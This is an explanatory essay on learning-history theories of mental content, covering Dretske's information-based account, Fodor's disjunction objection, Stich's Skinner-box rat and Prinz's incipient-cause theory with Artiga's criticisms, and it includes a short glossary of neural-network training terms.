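# Learning-history theories of mental content: Dretske, Prinz, Rupert and Usher

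## Causal theories of content and the two choices they must make

A theory of mental content is an attempt to explain how thoughts can be about things. Someone who believes that there is a dog in the yard is in some inner state, presumably a pattern of brain activity, and that state is about dogs rather than cats or the weather. Philosophers call such a state a representation. The content of a representation is what it is about, and its extension is the set of things it correctly applies to. If the content is dog, the extension includes every dog, even those the thinker will never meet. Each occurrence of a representation is called a tokening.

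Words and road signs have content too, but theirs is easier to explain because people have agreed on what they stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts the sign "%", which means percent by convention, with thoughts about percentages, which seem to need no convention. A theory of mental content must therefore explain how thoughts get their content without conventions. It must also explain how thoughts can be false. Spots on a child's face mean measles only in the sense that where there are such spots, there is measles, so if the child turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles. The belief that the child has measles, however, keeps its content even if it is false.

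Most causal theorists add that the explanation must be naturalistic, which means it may mention causes, laws and frequencies, but not meanings or intentions. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, requires the theorist to complete the schema "R represents S if and only if C" without using any word for meaning, belief, intention or the like in C. A theorist who appeals to what somebody meant by R still has to explain the content of that person's thoughts.

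Resemblance is one candidate for C, but Fodor gives two reasons for rejecting it. First, resemblance is symmetric and representation is not, since a thought can represent a tiger without the tiger representing the thought. Second, a thought about a particular tiger is about that tiger alone, even if others look exactly like it. Causation does better on both counts, because effects do not cause their causes, and only one of two identical tigers left a particular set of tracks.

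### The simple causal theory

On the simplest causal theory, a representation means whatever causes it. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, states this precisely for mental terms that stand for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. For a given person, the extension of such a term consists of all members of every natural kind whose members ever cause that person to token it.

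Nobody meets more than a tiny share of the world's cats, so a theorist needs some reason to include the rest in the extension of a representation of cats. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, notes that if the extension included only the cats that actually cause tokenings of the representation, its content could be black-and-white cat, or even one particular cat.

Suppose a woman has a representation that dogs regularly cause. We can call it R, since calling it DOG would assume the answer. At dusk she sees a distant fox, R occurs, and she mistakes the fox for a dog. In both cases, light from the animal forms an image on her retina, and the image starts the neural activity that ends in R. So dogs, at least one fox, and many retinal images have all caused R. The simple theory gives the wrong answer about the fox and no usable answer about the images.

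### The fox: no room for error

We would ordinarily say that the woman made a mistake that evening, because R means dog and the fox is not a dog. Her tokening of R was a misrepresentation, since something outside R's extension caused it. The simple theory rules out this description. The fox caused R, so foxes belong to R's extension. R therefore means dog-or-fox, and a thought with that content is true of a fox. Anything else that might cause R, such as a stuffed dog or a wolf, would be added to its content in the same way, so R could never misrepresent.

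Fodor reaches the same result with a more general argument. Suppose that a representation gets its truth condition, the state of affairs that would make it true, from its cause. A merely possible state of affairs cannot cause anything, so if this one caused the representation, it obtains and the representation is true. A representation would therefore have a truth condition only when it is true. Fodor does not regard this argument as decisive, but he holds that causal theorists of the time had found no way around it.

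Cummins gives two reasons why it does not help to dismiss the fox as a fluke and count only reliable causes. First, a fox at that distance and in that light would presumably cause R again, so the causal route is reliable once the circumstances are described in enough detail. Second, some errors are systematic. If a person always takes shrews for mice, shrews cause that person's mouse representation quite reliably.

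Using correlations instead of causes does not help either. Fodor observes that if both dogs and foxes set off R, then R correlates better with the class dog-or-fox than with dogs alone or foxes alone. A theorist who determines content by the best correlation will therefore conclude that R means dog-or-fox.

Fodor's paper gave this difficulty its best-known form, as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement or class built with "or"). The problem is to explain why a representation that dogs trigger, and foxes sometimes trigger, means dog and not dog-or-fox. Foxes are the most familiar unwanted cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list includes a dose of LSD, well-placed electrodes, a brain tumour, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?"

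In the last of these cases, someone who thinks of dogs on hearing the question has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the case to argue that the disjunction problem can arise where there is no false belief to explain. A solution must also make room for error, but that is not enough. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, points out that a theory may allow for some misrepresentation and still leave content indeterminate. Suppose that on some theory R meant dog-or-fox but not dog-or-fox-or-cat. The woman could then be wrong about cats, but the theory would still have the content wrong.

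### The retinal image: no choice of link

Suppose a causal theory can exclude foxes from what R means. A dog stands in full daylight, the woman looks at it, and R occurs. This tokening still has a chain of causes, including the dog, the light it reflects, the image on the retina and the activity in the optic nerve. If R means what causes it, it could equally mean any of these. Hearing raises the same problem, because the sound of barking, the vibration of the eardrum and the movement of a small bone in the ear all come between the dog and R. The chain also extends back before the dog, to its parents.

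A representation is produced by a chain of causes. Distal causes, such as objects, are far from the representation in this chain, while proximal causes, such as sensory stimulation, are close to it. The distality problem is to explain why a representation is about one link in the chain, such as a dog, and not another, such as the retinal image of the dog.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober require a theory of content to allow that some beliefs could be false and that some are about the external world. They don't require either of every belief. A theory should permit an eye doctor's thoughts about retinas, and it may even be acceptable if a few kinds of belief are never false.

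They also use a diagram to separate the two problems. The disjunction problem concerns alternatives at one point in the causal chain, while the distality problem concerns earlier and later links. Dog, fox and dog-or-fox are rival descriptions of what is standing in the field at one moment. Dog and dog-or-fox are related logically, since anything that is a dog is thereby a dog-or-fox and no process leads from one to the other, whereas the dog and the retinal image are related causally, since light has to travel from the dog to the eye before the image exists.

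Solving one problem need not solve the other. Some theorists have proposed to count as R's content only what causes R in normal conditions, with good light, a short distance and a clear view. That seems to rule out the fox at dusk, though this is open to question, since R might then mean dog-in-good-light. But it does not rule out the retinal image, which accompanies every dog the woman sees, whatever the conditions. A rule that content must lie outside the body would exclude the image but still allow R to mean dog-or-fox.

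The choice of link, however, affects what counts as an error. The fox at dusk might cast the same kind of image on the woman's retina as a dog would. She would then be mistaken if R means dog, but right if R means an image of that kind. A theorist could therefore keep the fox out of R's content by saying that R means the image, but then the woman would not have been thinking about an animal at all.

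### History as a way of sorting causes

Every causal theorist must distinguish the causes that fix the content of R from those that merely trigger it. Fodor's later answer appeals to an asymmetric dependence among causal laws, and other philosophers appeal to functions that evolution has given to brain states. Fred Dretske, Jesse Prinz, Robert Rupert and Marius Usher have offered learning-history theories, in which the distinction can depend on the causes that acted on R while the thinker was acquiring it or during its use since. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner groups these theories with those that ground content in evolution and calls them all backward-looking.

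- Dretske's 1981 theory makes content depend on a learning period, a stretch of training in which R occurs only when a dog is present, so that a fox that triggers R afterwards produces an error.
- For Prinz, R refers to dogs if a dog was its incipient cause, the thing that first caused the concept to form, and if dogs also cause R in all nearby possible worlds where the woman has it.
- Rupert looks at all the occasions on which members of a natural kind caused any mental term in her, works out the share on which they caused R, and assigns R to the kind with the highest share.
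- According to Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, R represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, which need not be the class that caused it on a given occasion.

The appeal of these proposals is easiest to see with the fox. It appeared too late, or foxes in general trigger R too rarely, to change what R means. It is less obvious that past causes can settle whether R means the dog or its retinal image. Every dog the woman has seen produced a retinal image, so for sight, her history with dogs matches her history with their images.

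### Forward and backward probability

Several of these theories depend on conditional probabilities, and the direction of those probabilities matters a great deal. The forward probability, P(R given S), is the probability of the representation given the thing, such as how likely R is when there is a dog. The backward probability, P(S given R), is the probability of the thing given the representation, such as how likely it is that there is a dog when R occurs. "Backward" here means from effect to cause. It doesn't refer to the past, and it is unrelated to Buckner's use of "backward-looking".

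The two can point to different things. Suppose that the woman lives at the edge of a forest and has had 200 encounters, 20 with dogs and 180 with foxes, mostly in poor light, and that nothing else sets off R. (The figures are invented.)

| Thing encountered | Encounters | Encounters that produce R | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dogs | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
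| Foxes | 180 | 36 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Dogs are far better at producing R, and yet most occurrences of R come from foxes, simply because there are so many foxes about. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation:

P(S given R) = P(R given S) × P(S) / P(R)

Here P(S) is how common the thing is, and P(R) is how common the representation is. For dogs, the backward probability is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.27, or one third. If the foxes moved away, the forward probability for dogs would stay the same, but the backward probability would rise to 1.

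Dretske requires a backward probability, that of a dog given R, to be 1 during the learning period. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, by Artiga and Sebastián, classifies Rupert's theory as using only forward probabilities and Usher's as using both. Prinz uses neither, since how often dogs have gone together with R makes no difference to either of the two conditions. All of these probabilities must be facts about the world, such as frequencies, whether or not anybody knows them. They can't be degrees of belief because, as Roche and Sober note, beliefs already have content, and content is what the theorist set out to explain.

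### Terms for neural networks

Artificial neural networks also acquire inner states through exposure to examples, so they are a natural test case for theories of this kind. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects another. A training program feeds the network examples from a body of data called the training corpus, measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this a very large number of times. In a language model, the input consists of text units, each a word or a piece of a word, and in the basic form of training the desired output is the next unit.

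A feature is a unit or direction in a network's internal activity that responds to a recognisable pattern in the input. A single unit might become active whenever a picture contains a dog. A direction is a particular combination of activity across many units, and it can respond to dogs even when no single unit does. Features form gradually, as a by-product of small changes to the weights during training. Programmers do not usually write them by hand.

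## Dretske: content fixed during a learning period

Fred Dretske published the oldest of the four theories in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He wanted to explain thought in terms of something that exists whether or not anyone is thinking. He chose information, in roughly the sense that tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Information of this kind can't be false, so Dretske used the learning period to explain how it could give rise to beliefs, which can be.

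### Information

Dretske starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a source produces and how much of it gets through a channel. A throw of a fair die produces log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, whichever face comes up. That isn't enough for a theory of content, because someone who sees a three has learned something different from someone who sees a five. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, therefore defines what information a single signal carries. A signal r carries the information that s is F when two conditions hold:

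P(s is F given r and k) = 1

P(s is F given k alone) < 1

Here s is an object, F is a property, and k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if the probability of fuel given the reading (a backward probability) is 1. The receiver's knowledge matters when, for example, a chess player hears that a knight is not on one square. She can conclude that it is on another only if she already knows that other pieces occupy the remaining squares it could be on. Dretske thinks k can be eliminated by applying the definition again to whatever the receiver learned earlier, which would answer the worry that a naturalistic definition should not mention knowledge.

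The probability must also rest on a law. If two telephones ring at the same moment by coincidence, neither carries information about the other. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries no information about the house next door, even if it is 72°F there too, because the reading would have been the same if the neighbours had turned their heating off. The information a signal carries therefore depends on what would have happened as well as on what did, and Fodor's main objection relies on this.

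Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1 because a lower threshold would cause problems when pieces of information are combined or passed along. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal that made it 0.91 probable that s is F, and 0.91 probable that s is G, would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that s is both F and G, since the probability of that is only about 0.83 if the two are independent. Chains of signals would have the same problem. Under what Dretske calls the xerox principle, a perfect copy of a copy should carry whatever the original carried, but information could be lost over two links of 0.91 each even though each link met the threshold. Dretske also wants to keep information close to knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and any other threshold below 1 would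 be arbitrary. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, Suppes still thought the requirement was a mistake, though not fatal to Dretske's general plan.

An obvious worry is that hardly anything is that certain. The spring in a voltmeter might weaken, or a prankster might interfere with the wires. Dretske replies that we always hold some conditions fixed when we ask what information an instrument carries. He calls these channel conditions and sets the probability that they change at 0. He admits that what we are entitled to hold fixed is partly arbitrary, or at least pragmatic.

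The definition implies that information is never false. If the probability of fuel given the reading is 1, there is fuel whenever the gauge gives that reading. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. So a theorist who equated R's content with the information each tokening carries could not say that the woman was wrong about the fox.

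### From information to content

A signal usually carries many pieces of information. One that carries the information that a figure is a square, for example, also carries the information that it is a rectangle. A belief needs a single content, and Dretske selects the most specific piece of information that the belief state carries about its object. He says that the state carries this information in digital form, while sensory experience carries information in analog form, mixed with much else. When someone glances around a well-lit room of 28 people, their experience contains the information that there are 28, but they form no belief about the number. Recognising an apple as an apple means keeping the information that it is an apple and dropping the information about its colour, its size and the orange next to it.

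For Dretske, learning a concept involves learning which differences to ignore. In his example, a teacher shows a child birds and things that aren't birds, and gives her feedback. The birds differ in colour, shape and posture. If the lessons succeed, the child forms an inner structure that responds in the same way to all the birds and to none of the other things. Dretske doesn't explain how this happens. In a passage from his 1981 book, quoted by Fodor, he adds that the teacher takes special care to make the incoming signals strong enough to carry the information.

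After the learning period, nobody takes such care. The child sees an airplane, the same structure becomes active, and she says "bird". Dretske counts this as a false belief, because the structure developed to carry the information that something is a bird. This activation is about birds even though it carries no information that a bird is there. Dretske compares it to a patch of blue ink on a map, which means that there is water at that spot even if the mapmaker made a mistake, because mapmakers use ink of that type to carry information about water. In both cases, the particular instance gets its meaning from its type. Mapmakers assign the ink its role by convention, while a neural structure acquires its role through training.

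The woman at dusk is a similar case. R formed when she was small, in response to dogs she could see clearly, and it formed to carry the information that something is a dog. The fox produces another token of the same type, so that token also means dog and is false.

Dretske also has to explain why training fixes one content and not another that goes with it. Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so a structure that perfectly tracks water in the lessons also perfectly tracks the presence of oxygen atoms. Dretske answers that the child's representation means water because she responds to the properties of the signal that carry the information about water. We could show this by testing her with rust or air, which contain oxygen but would not make her respond. That seems right, but rust and air were never in the lessons, so Dretske is relying on what the child would do outside her actual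 training. This makes it hard for him to object when Fodor does the same.

### Whether learning ever ends

Fodor calls the appeal to a learning period ingenious but hopeless. Part of his case concerns the end of the period, and it can be set out like this:

1. On Dretske's theory, a tokening of R can be false only if it comes after the learning period.
2. Nothing marks the moment at which a person stops learning to use R and begins to use it in earnest.
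3. So nothing marks the point from which tokenings of R can be false.

Fodor allows that some idealisation might help, but doubts that it would give a boundary firm enough to support the distinction between truth and falsity. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a child's correct and incorrect uses of a word are thoroughly mixed before she settles on one use, if she ever does. Buckner points out that experts go on improving for decades. Childhood learning has no definite end point like the step at which engineers can choose to halt a neural network's training.

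A blurred boundary doesn't obviously refute the theory, though. Nobody can say exactly when dusk begins, but we can still distinguish noon from midnight. If learning tapers off, it will be unclear whether some early tokenings are errors, as it often is with small children. A two-year-old who calls a cow "dog" may be making a mistake or may be using the word more broadly than adults do.

A bigger problem is that R must be a perfect indicator of dogs throughout the learning period. Cummins notes that creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. Dretske could stipulate that only a stretch of perfect performance counts as genuine learning, but then there may be no genuine learning. *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6*, from a course at the University of Houston, makes the related complaint that it seems backwards to make error impossible during learning, when learners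 make more mistakes than anyone else. The notes also suggest a reply, which is that a learner's mistakes are failures to behave in ways that are good for her, and not yet false representations. This may be right, but it doesn't restore the perfect correlation. If the girl's R occurs in front of a cow, the probability of a dog given R falls below 1, even if her mistake isn't a false representation.

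Fodor also complains that the theory covers only learned representations, so that innate ones could never be false. This is probably his weakest point. A theory of learned concepts could leave innate states to an evolutionary theory, and the Houston notes raise the question of whether the restriction might even be a merit. But Fodor does show that the restriction would force Dretske to draw a sharp line between mental states and natural signs, since smoke represents fire and tree rings represent age without any learning.

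### The fox on the last day of training

Fodor's main objection would stand even if learning ended with a whistle and the girl never made a mistake before it blew. In terms of the fox, it runs as follows:

1. During training, R occurs when a dog is present and at no other time.
2. After training, a fox causes R. (Dretske needs cases like this, since they are his errors.)
3. If a fox can cause R after training, a fox would have caused R during training, had one come along.
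4. What information R carries depends on what would cause it, as well as on what did.
5. So training linked R to dog-or-fox, and not to dog.
6. The content of R is the information that training linked it to, so R means dog-or-fox and the later tokening is true.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the student meets the fox immediately after graduating. If she had met it just before, it would have triggered the same representation, so we could equally say that she had learned to represent foxes or dogs.

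Cummins asks how R could have been a perfect indicator of dogs during training if it can later occur without a dog. The Houston notes put this in terms of dispositions, using mice and shrews as the example. Which animals the learner happened to meet does not change what would set off her representation. If a shrew would always have set it off, it indicated mouse-or-shrew from the start.

Cummins adds that a tokening caused by a shrew carries no information about a mouse, and so can't have mouse as its content. Dretske can answer this with the map, since on his view the type of structure has the content and each tokening inherits it. That doesn't answer the objection about dispositions, because the dispositions also belong to the type.

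If Dretske counted only the encounters that actually took place, he would lose his reason for saying that the thermometer carries no information about the house next door. He would also have trouble with dogs that the girl never met, since a finite set of lessons fits dog, dog-or-fox, and dog-seen-before-Tuesday equally well. Fodor points out that elsewhere Dretske does count encounters that never took place. Dretske's example is a planet with two liquids that nobody can tell apart, H₂O and a different chemical, XYZ. He holds that someone who learns the concept of water there from samples of XYZ alone has a concept that covers both. H₂O played no part in the training, but it would have produced the same response.

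A more promising reply denies that the fox would have caused R during training. The teacher showed the girl animals at close range and in good light, and under those conditions she would have seen that a fox was not a dog. The dusk misled her, and the lessons did not take place at dusk. This reply also bears on a dilemma that Fodor set out in 1990 and that Rønning (2008) reconstructs in *Naturalizing Meaning* with a cat on a dark night. If such a cat would have triggered "dog" during the lessons, then "dog" means dog or cat-on-a-dark-night, and applying it to the cat is no error. If the cat would not have triggered "dog" then, there is no reason to think it would later, and again there is no error. But the fact that conditions have got worse since the lessons may well be a reason to think it would.

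The reply covers mistakes due to poor conditions, but not mistaking a shrew for a mouse when the shrew looks like a mouse in any light. It also needs some reason to think that R keeps its content when the conditions change. Fodor makes this point about tree rings, in discussing a related theory of Dennis Stampe's. Suppose that in normal years the rings represent the tree's age, and that a wood-boring insect then makes a mark just like a ring. It doesn't follow that the mark misrepresents the tree's age, since it might represent the insect's damage, or nothing. Dretske could say that the mark is a token of the same type as the rings, but the dispute is about whether a type keeps one content across good and bad conditions.

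### The teacher's corrections

Fodor considers another reply Dretske could make. If a fox had turned up during the lessons, the teacher would have corrected the girl for calling it a dog, but not for calling a dog a dog. Both animals would have triggered R, but Dretske could use the difference in correction to exclude the fox from what R means.

Fodor thinks that neither he nor Dretske should accept this. Dretske can't, because on his theory the correlation between R and the world determines what R means, and now the teacher's approval determines it instead. Fodor can't, because the teacher chooses which responses to approve based on what she intends the girl to learn. An intention to teach the girl about dogs is already about dogs, so the theory would no longer be naturalistic.

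If we describe the corrections without mentioning intentions, just as the teacher's pattern of nodding at some of the girl's responses and shaking her head at others, we get the wrong content, because teachers make mistakes too. If the teacher would also have taken the distant fox for a dog, she would have nodded, and her pattern of nods picks out dogs and foxes at dusk. To get the content dog instead, we have to say that she would have nodded by mistake, and we can only say that if we know what she meant to teach.

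Corrections needn't come from a person, however. An animal that eats the wrong berry gets sick, whatever anybody intended. Dretske's later theory makes more use of such consequences.

### Structuring causes

Dretske's first change was to introduce functions. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating fuel even when someone has filled the tank with water, so it then misrepresents the tank as full of fuel. Cummins, discussing a 1986 paper in which Dretske takes this approach, argues that it does not solve the disjunction problem. Dretske accepts that a state has the function of indicating mice only if it would correlate with mice under optimal conditions. We therefore have to know which conditions are optimal before we can determine whether the state's function is to indicate mice or mice-or-shrews, and the appeal to functions does not specify those conditions.

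In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gives an account of where mental states get their functions. His larger aim is to show that what we believe makes a difference to what we do, even if nerve cells cause every movement we make. He relies on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature in the house falls below 68°F. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is somebody's having connected the thermostat to the heater, which explains why it turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske's later paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* gives a similar example, in which moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

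Suppose that an inner state C indicates some condition F, meaning that C occurs only when F does. Suppose also that a movement M brings a reward when F obtains. Conditioning then strengthens the link from C to M until C regularly causes M. If the link formed because C indicated F, then according to Dretske C has acquired the function of indicating F, and F is its content. If C later occurs without F, it misrepresents, because it fails to perform that function.

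Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, works through the case of a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a bar that, in this case, delivers food only if pressed while a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state C that occurs when the light is on, but at first C plays no part in bar pressing. After the rat has been fed enough times for pressing the bar in the light, C causes it to press. C acquired this role because it indicated the light, so its function is now to indicate the light, and Dretske would count it as a belief or something close to one. If a researcher later set off C in the dark with an electrode, the rat would press the bar and would be wrong about the light.

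This improves on Dretske's 1981 account in at least one respect. The food strengthens the link whether or not anyone intends the rat to learn about lights, so the content doesn't have to come from a teacher's thoughts. Dretske also no longer needs a definite moment when training ends, although he still needs a fact about why the link formed.

It is less clear that content does the explaining. Ludwig objects that C gets its function only after it has come to cause M, so the function cannot explain why C causes M. The explanation is that C used to indicate F. One could reply that the content at least points us to that earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we should not then cite the fact directly. He also doubts that the model extends from rats to people, whose beliefs are not tied to any one movement. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing,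 depending on what else he believes and wants. Similarly, the woman's R may lead her to whistle, cross the road or reach for a biscuit. If learning recruits a state to produce one kind of movement, it is hard to see how this would give R its content.

### Determinate content or room for error

Stich's main complaint is about the rat. In his version of the box, the experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and also closes switch B. Switch B connects the bar to the food dispenser. So C indicates that the light is on, but it also indicates that switch A is closed, that switch B is closed, that pressing the bar will bring a piece of Rat Chow, and that pressing it will bring food. It even indicates that the city's power grid is working. Stich is happy to set the power grid aside, but he can't tell which of the others C has the function of indicating, and Dretske offers no analysis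 of functions that would decide. (C indicates the pattern of light on the rat's retina as well, a rival that Dretske tries to exclude by a separate argument.)

This matters for error because, once something in the box changes, some of the candidates can be true while others are false. In each of the following invented cases, the light is on and C occurs as usual.

| Possible content of C | The food dispenser jams | Cheese replaces the Rat Chow | The light comes on but switch B stays open |
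|---|---|---|---|
| The light is on | True | True | True |
| Switch B is closed | True | True | False |
| Pressing will bring Rat Chow | False | False | False |
| Pressing will bring food | False | True | False |

Until we know what C means, we can't say in which of these cases the rat is mistaken. The same problem arises outside the laboratory. Stich describes a dog, Fido, whose owner beats him when drunk. The owner also fumbles with the lock when drunk, and Fido has learned to hide at the sound. Fido's inner state might mean that there is a certain noise, that his owner is drunk, or that he will get a beating unless he hides.

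Buckner argues that Dretske can't have both determinate content and a believable account of error, because Dretske wavers between a strict and a weak notion of indication. On the strict notion, the probability of F given C has to be 1 while learning recruits C. This narrows down the content by ruling out anything less than perfectly correlated with C. But it also requires a learner who makes no errors, as Dretske's 1981 account did. Real learners make mistakes in training, encounter misleading signals, and often settle for a rule that works well enough.

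On the weak notion, the probability can be lower, and error is possible even during training. But then C indicates many things to different degrees. Buckner's example is a bird that snaps at flies. The state that controls the snapping might mean housefly, fly, prey, or small dark moving speck, and each of these correlates with the bird's rewards to some extent. Choosing the candidate with the highest backward probability wouldn't help. Every housefly is a fly and every fly is prey for this bird, so the broader description is always at least as probable. The best correlation favoured dog-or-fox over dog for the same reason.

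Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, show that we can easily allow for error once we drop the requirement of probability 1. Suppose R has a certain content exactly when the two are positively correlated, meaning that the content is more probable given R than without it. For the woman near the forest, dogs and R were positively correlated, so R could mean dog even though foxes produced most of its tokenings. But if we add to her encounters some cars and trees that never produce R, dog-or-fox is also positively correlated with R, so we still need something else to choose between the two contents.

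Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies because monarchs taste foul. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the noxious substance. Dretske can't say that the bird's inner state means monarch, even though the bird learned its lesson from monarchs. The Houston notes give the reason, using an imaginary stinging creature and a harmless model of it. On Dretske's theory, learning recruits a state because of what the state indicates. If viceroys are common and also set off the state, then it only ever indicated monarchs-or-viceroys, and a bird that avoids a viceroy has made no mistake. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, likewise concludes that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that adding learning to natural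 indication does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

Even strict indication can leave the content undetermined. Stich imagines a species of bird that lives all across a state. At one end there are only monarchs, so the birds' inner state indicates monarchs. At the other end viceroys are plentiful, so it indicates monarchs-or-viceroys. Viceroys become steadily rarer toward the monarch-only end, and there is no principled point at which one content gives way to the other. When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, Dretske's theory doesn't settle whether the bird has made a mistake.

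## Prinz: the first cause of a concept

Dretske's 1981 theory requires a training period in which the learner makes no mistakes, while Jesse Prinz's requires only one good encounter, the one in which the concept forms. Someone who formed her dog concept on seeing a dog can misapply it the next time, and Prinz doesn't have to say when her training ended.

Prinz developed the theory in a paper of 2000, "The Duality of Content", and in his 2002 book *Furnishing the Mind*. The book defends concept empiricism, the view that all human concepts are copies of perceptual representations or combinations of such copies. Its theory of content, as Artiga sets it out, has two conditions. A concept C has X as its content if and only if:

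1. An X was the incipient cause of C, meaning that an X caused C to form.
2. Xs nomologically covary with C, meaning that they cause C in every nearby possible world where the person has C.

A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and nearby worlds differ only slightly from the actual one. Prinz thinks the two conditions hold for the great majority of concepts and allows that a few get their content differently. He sometimes adds that Xs need to cause C only when other things are equal. Artiga leaves out this qualification because it would require Prinz to say which conditions count as normal without mentioning content.

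When the woman who mistook a fox for a dog was small, a dog caused R to form. Dogs would still cause R if they were a little taller or her eyesight a little worse, so R means dog. Foxes did not cause R to form, so she made an error when she tokened R at dusk. Fodor's main objection to Dretske has no force against Prinz, because it relied on what would have happened if a fox had appeared during training. For Prinz, it is enough that no fox was there when R formed.

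### Water and its look-alike

Covariation alone would make a concept's content far too broad. The standard illustration is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and oceans is XYZ, the water look-alike in Dretske's example. If XYZ filled the oceans in nearby worlds, it would cause a person's water concept there as H₂O does here, and her concept would mean H₂O-or-XYZ. Artiga points out that the concept would also cover anything else in nearby worlds that resembled water closely enough.

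The incipient-cause condition rules out these look-alikes. A person on Earth formed her "water" concept in response to H₂O, so it means H₂O. Her double on Twin Earth formed hers in response to XYZ, so it means XYZ, even if the two are exactly alike inside.

The first cause alone can't determine what R represents either. The dog that caused R to form was also an animal, a brown thing and something near a gate. Other brown things don't cause R, so covariation rules out brown things as what R represents. According to a critical notice of Prinz's book, also titled *Furnishing the Mind* (2006), covariation determines what sort of concept C is and which look-alikes would trigger it, and the actual history of C then determines which of these candidates it represents. Prinz also expects covariation to rule out retinal images.

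The emphasis on origins comes partly from Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to Kripke, a name refers to whatever somebody first gave it to, even if later speakers have mostly false beliefs about its bearer. Prinz takes from Dretske the idea that early encounters have a special role in fixing content. But they disagree about someone on Dretske's planet with two liquids who learns the concept of water from XYZ alone. On Prinz's theory, this person has a concept of XYZ only, whereas Dretske held that it is a concept of both liquids.

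### The same concept in another world

The covariation condition concerns worlds where the person has C, so Prinz needs a way to tell whether a concept in another world is C. He can't identify C by its content, because content is what he is trying to explain.

Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, imagines that John wins the lottery, cancels a trip to Morocco and goes to China instead. There he comes across an exotic fruit, wonders what people call it and how they cook it, and so forms a concept of it. In the nearby worlds he doesn't win, so he goes to Morocco, comes across a different fruit and wonders the same things. If he has the same concept in Morocco as in China, the Chinese fruit doesn't cause it in all nearby worlds, and his actual concept isn't about that fruit. Prinz would like to reply that these are two concepts. Artiga answers that we can suppose they play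 the same role in John's reasoning and behaviour, which leaves Prinz no grounds for separating them.

But Prinz has other grounds. He identifies concepts with proxytypes, small sets of stored perceptual representations that stand in for a category when someone thinks about it. In *Furnishing the Mind*, he counts two proxytypes as the same if they detect the same sets of appearances. If the two fruits look different, John has a different proxytype in each country and the Moroccan worlds don't count. If they look the same, he has one proxytype, which the Chinese fruit would also trigger in the Moroccan worlds if he met it there. Prinz starts from the idea that a concept refers to what would reliably cause it, so this may be enough, and the fruit case does not seem to be much of a problem for his theory.

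### Kinds, appearances and individuals

When John sees a monarch butterfly, he sees a member of a species, something with a certain look, and one particular insect. His concept could be about any of these. Prinz calls this the semantic-marker problem, and he offers three tests for a concept C that Xs cause:

- C is a concept of a kind if Xs would still cause it had they looked different.
- C is a concept of an appearance if Xs would not cause it had they always looked different.
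- C is a concept of an individual if, of all the objects that look exactly like X, at most one would cause it.

Suppose a mutation had turned every monarch green. Green monarchs should still cause John's concept if it is about the species, but not if it is about the orange and black pattern.

Prinz presents the tests as refinements of the covariation condition. Artiga argues that they are new conditions, because a world where monarchs look different may be very far from ours. A bigger difficulty is that the test for kinds fits badly with the way Prinz tells concepts apart. If a concept is the same only when it detects the same appearances, then in any world where John has his concept, it responds to orange and black insects and not to green monarchs. By these tests, nearly all perceptual concepts would be concepts of appearances. The reviewer in *Furnishing the Mind* suspects that Prinz's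 account of reference is incompatible with his account of what concepts are, and the two seem to clash here.

The test for individuals also looks doubtful. If somebody shows the woman perfect copies of a dog she owns, one at a time, each copy will presumably make her think of her own dog. She would be wrong each time, but the test concerns only what would cause the concept.

### Monarch, butterfly and insect

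Artiga's first objection is that Prinz's two conditions don't determine what John's concept is about, even if we ignore appearances and individuals. A monarch caused the concept to form, and monarchs are butterflies, so a butterfly caused it to form. In every nearby world where monarchs cause it, butterflies cause it too, because monarchs are also butterflies there. The argument also applies to insects and animals. Artiga concludes that on this theory the content of John's concept is monarch or butterfly or insect and so on, and that every other concept has the same problem. Prinz's three tests don't help, since monarch, butterfly and insect are all kinds.

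Artiga then tries to repair the tests on Prinz's behalf by comparing any two properties X and Y that both satisfy Prinz's conditions. The new test looks at the nearest worlds where the person has C and Xs are not Ys. If Xs still cause C there, C represents X and not Y. If they don't, C does not represent X. To decide between monarch and butterfly, we look at worlds that have butterflies but no monarchs. If butterflies never cause John's concept there, it isn't a concept of butterflies.

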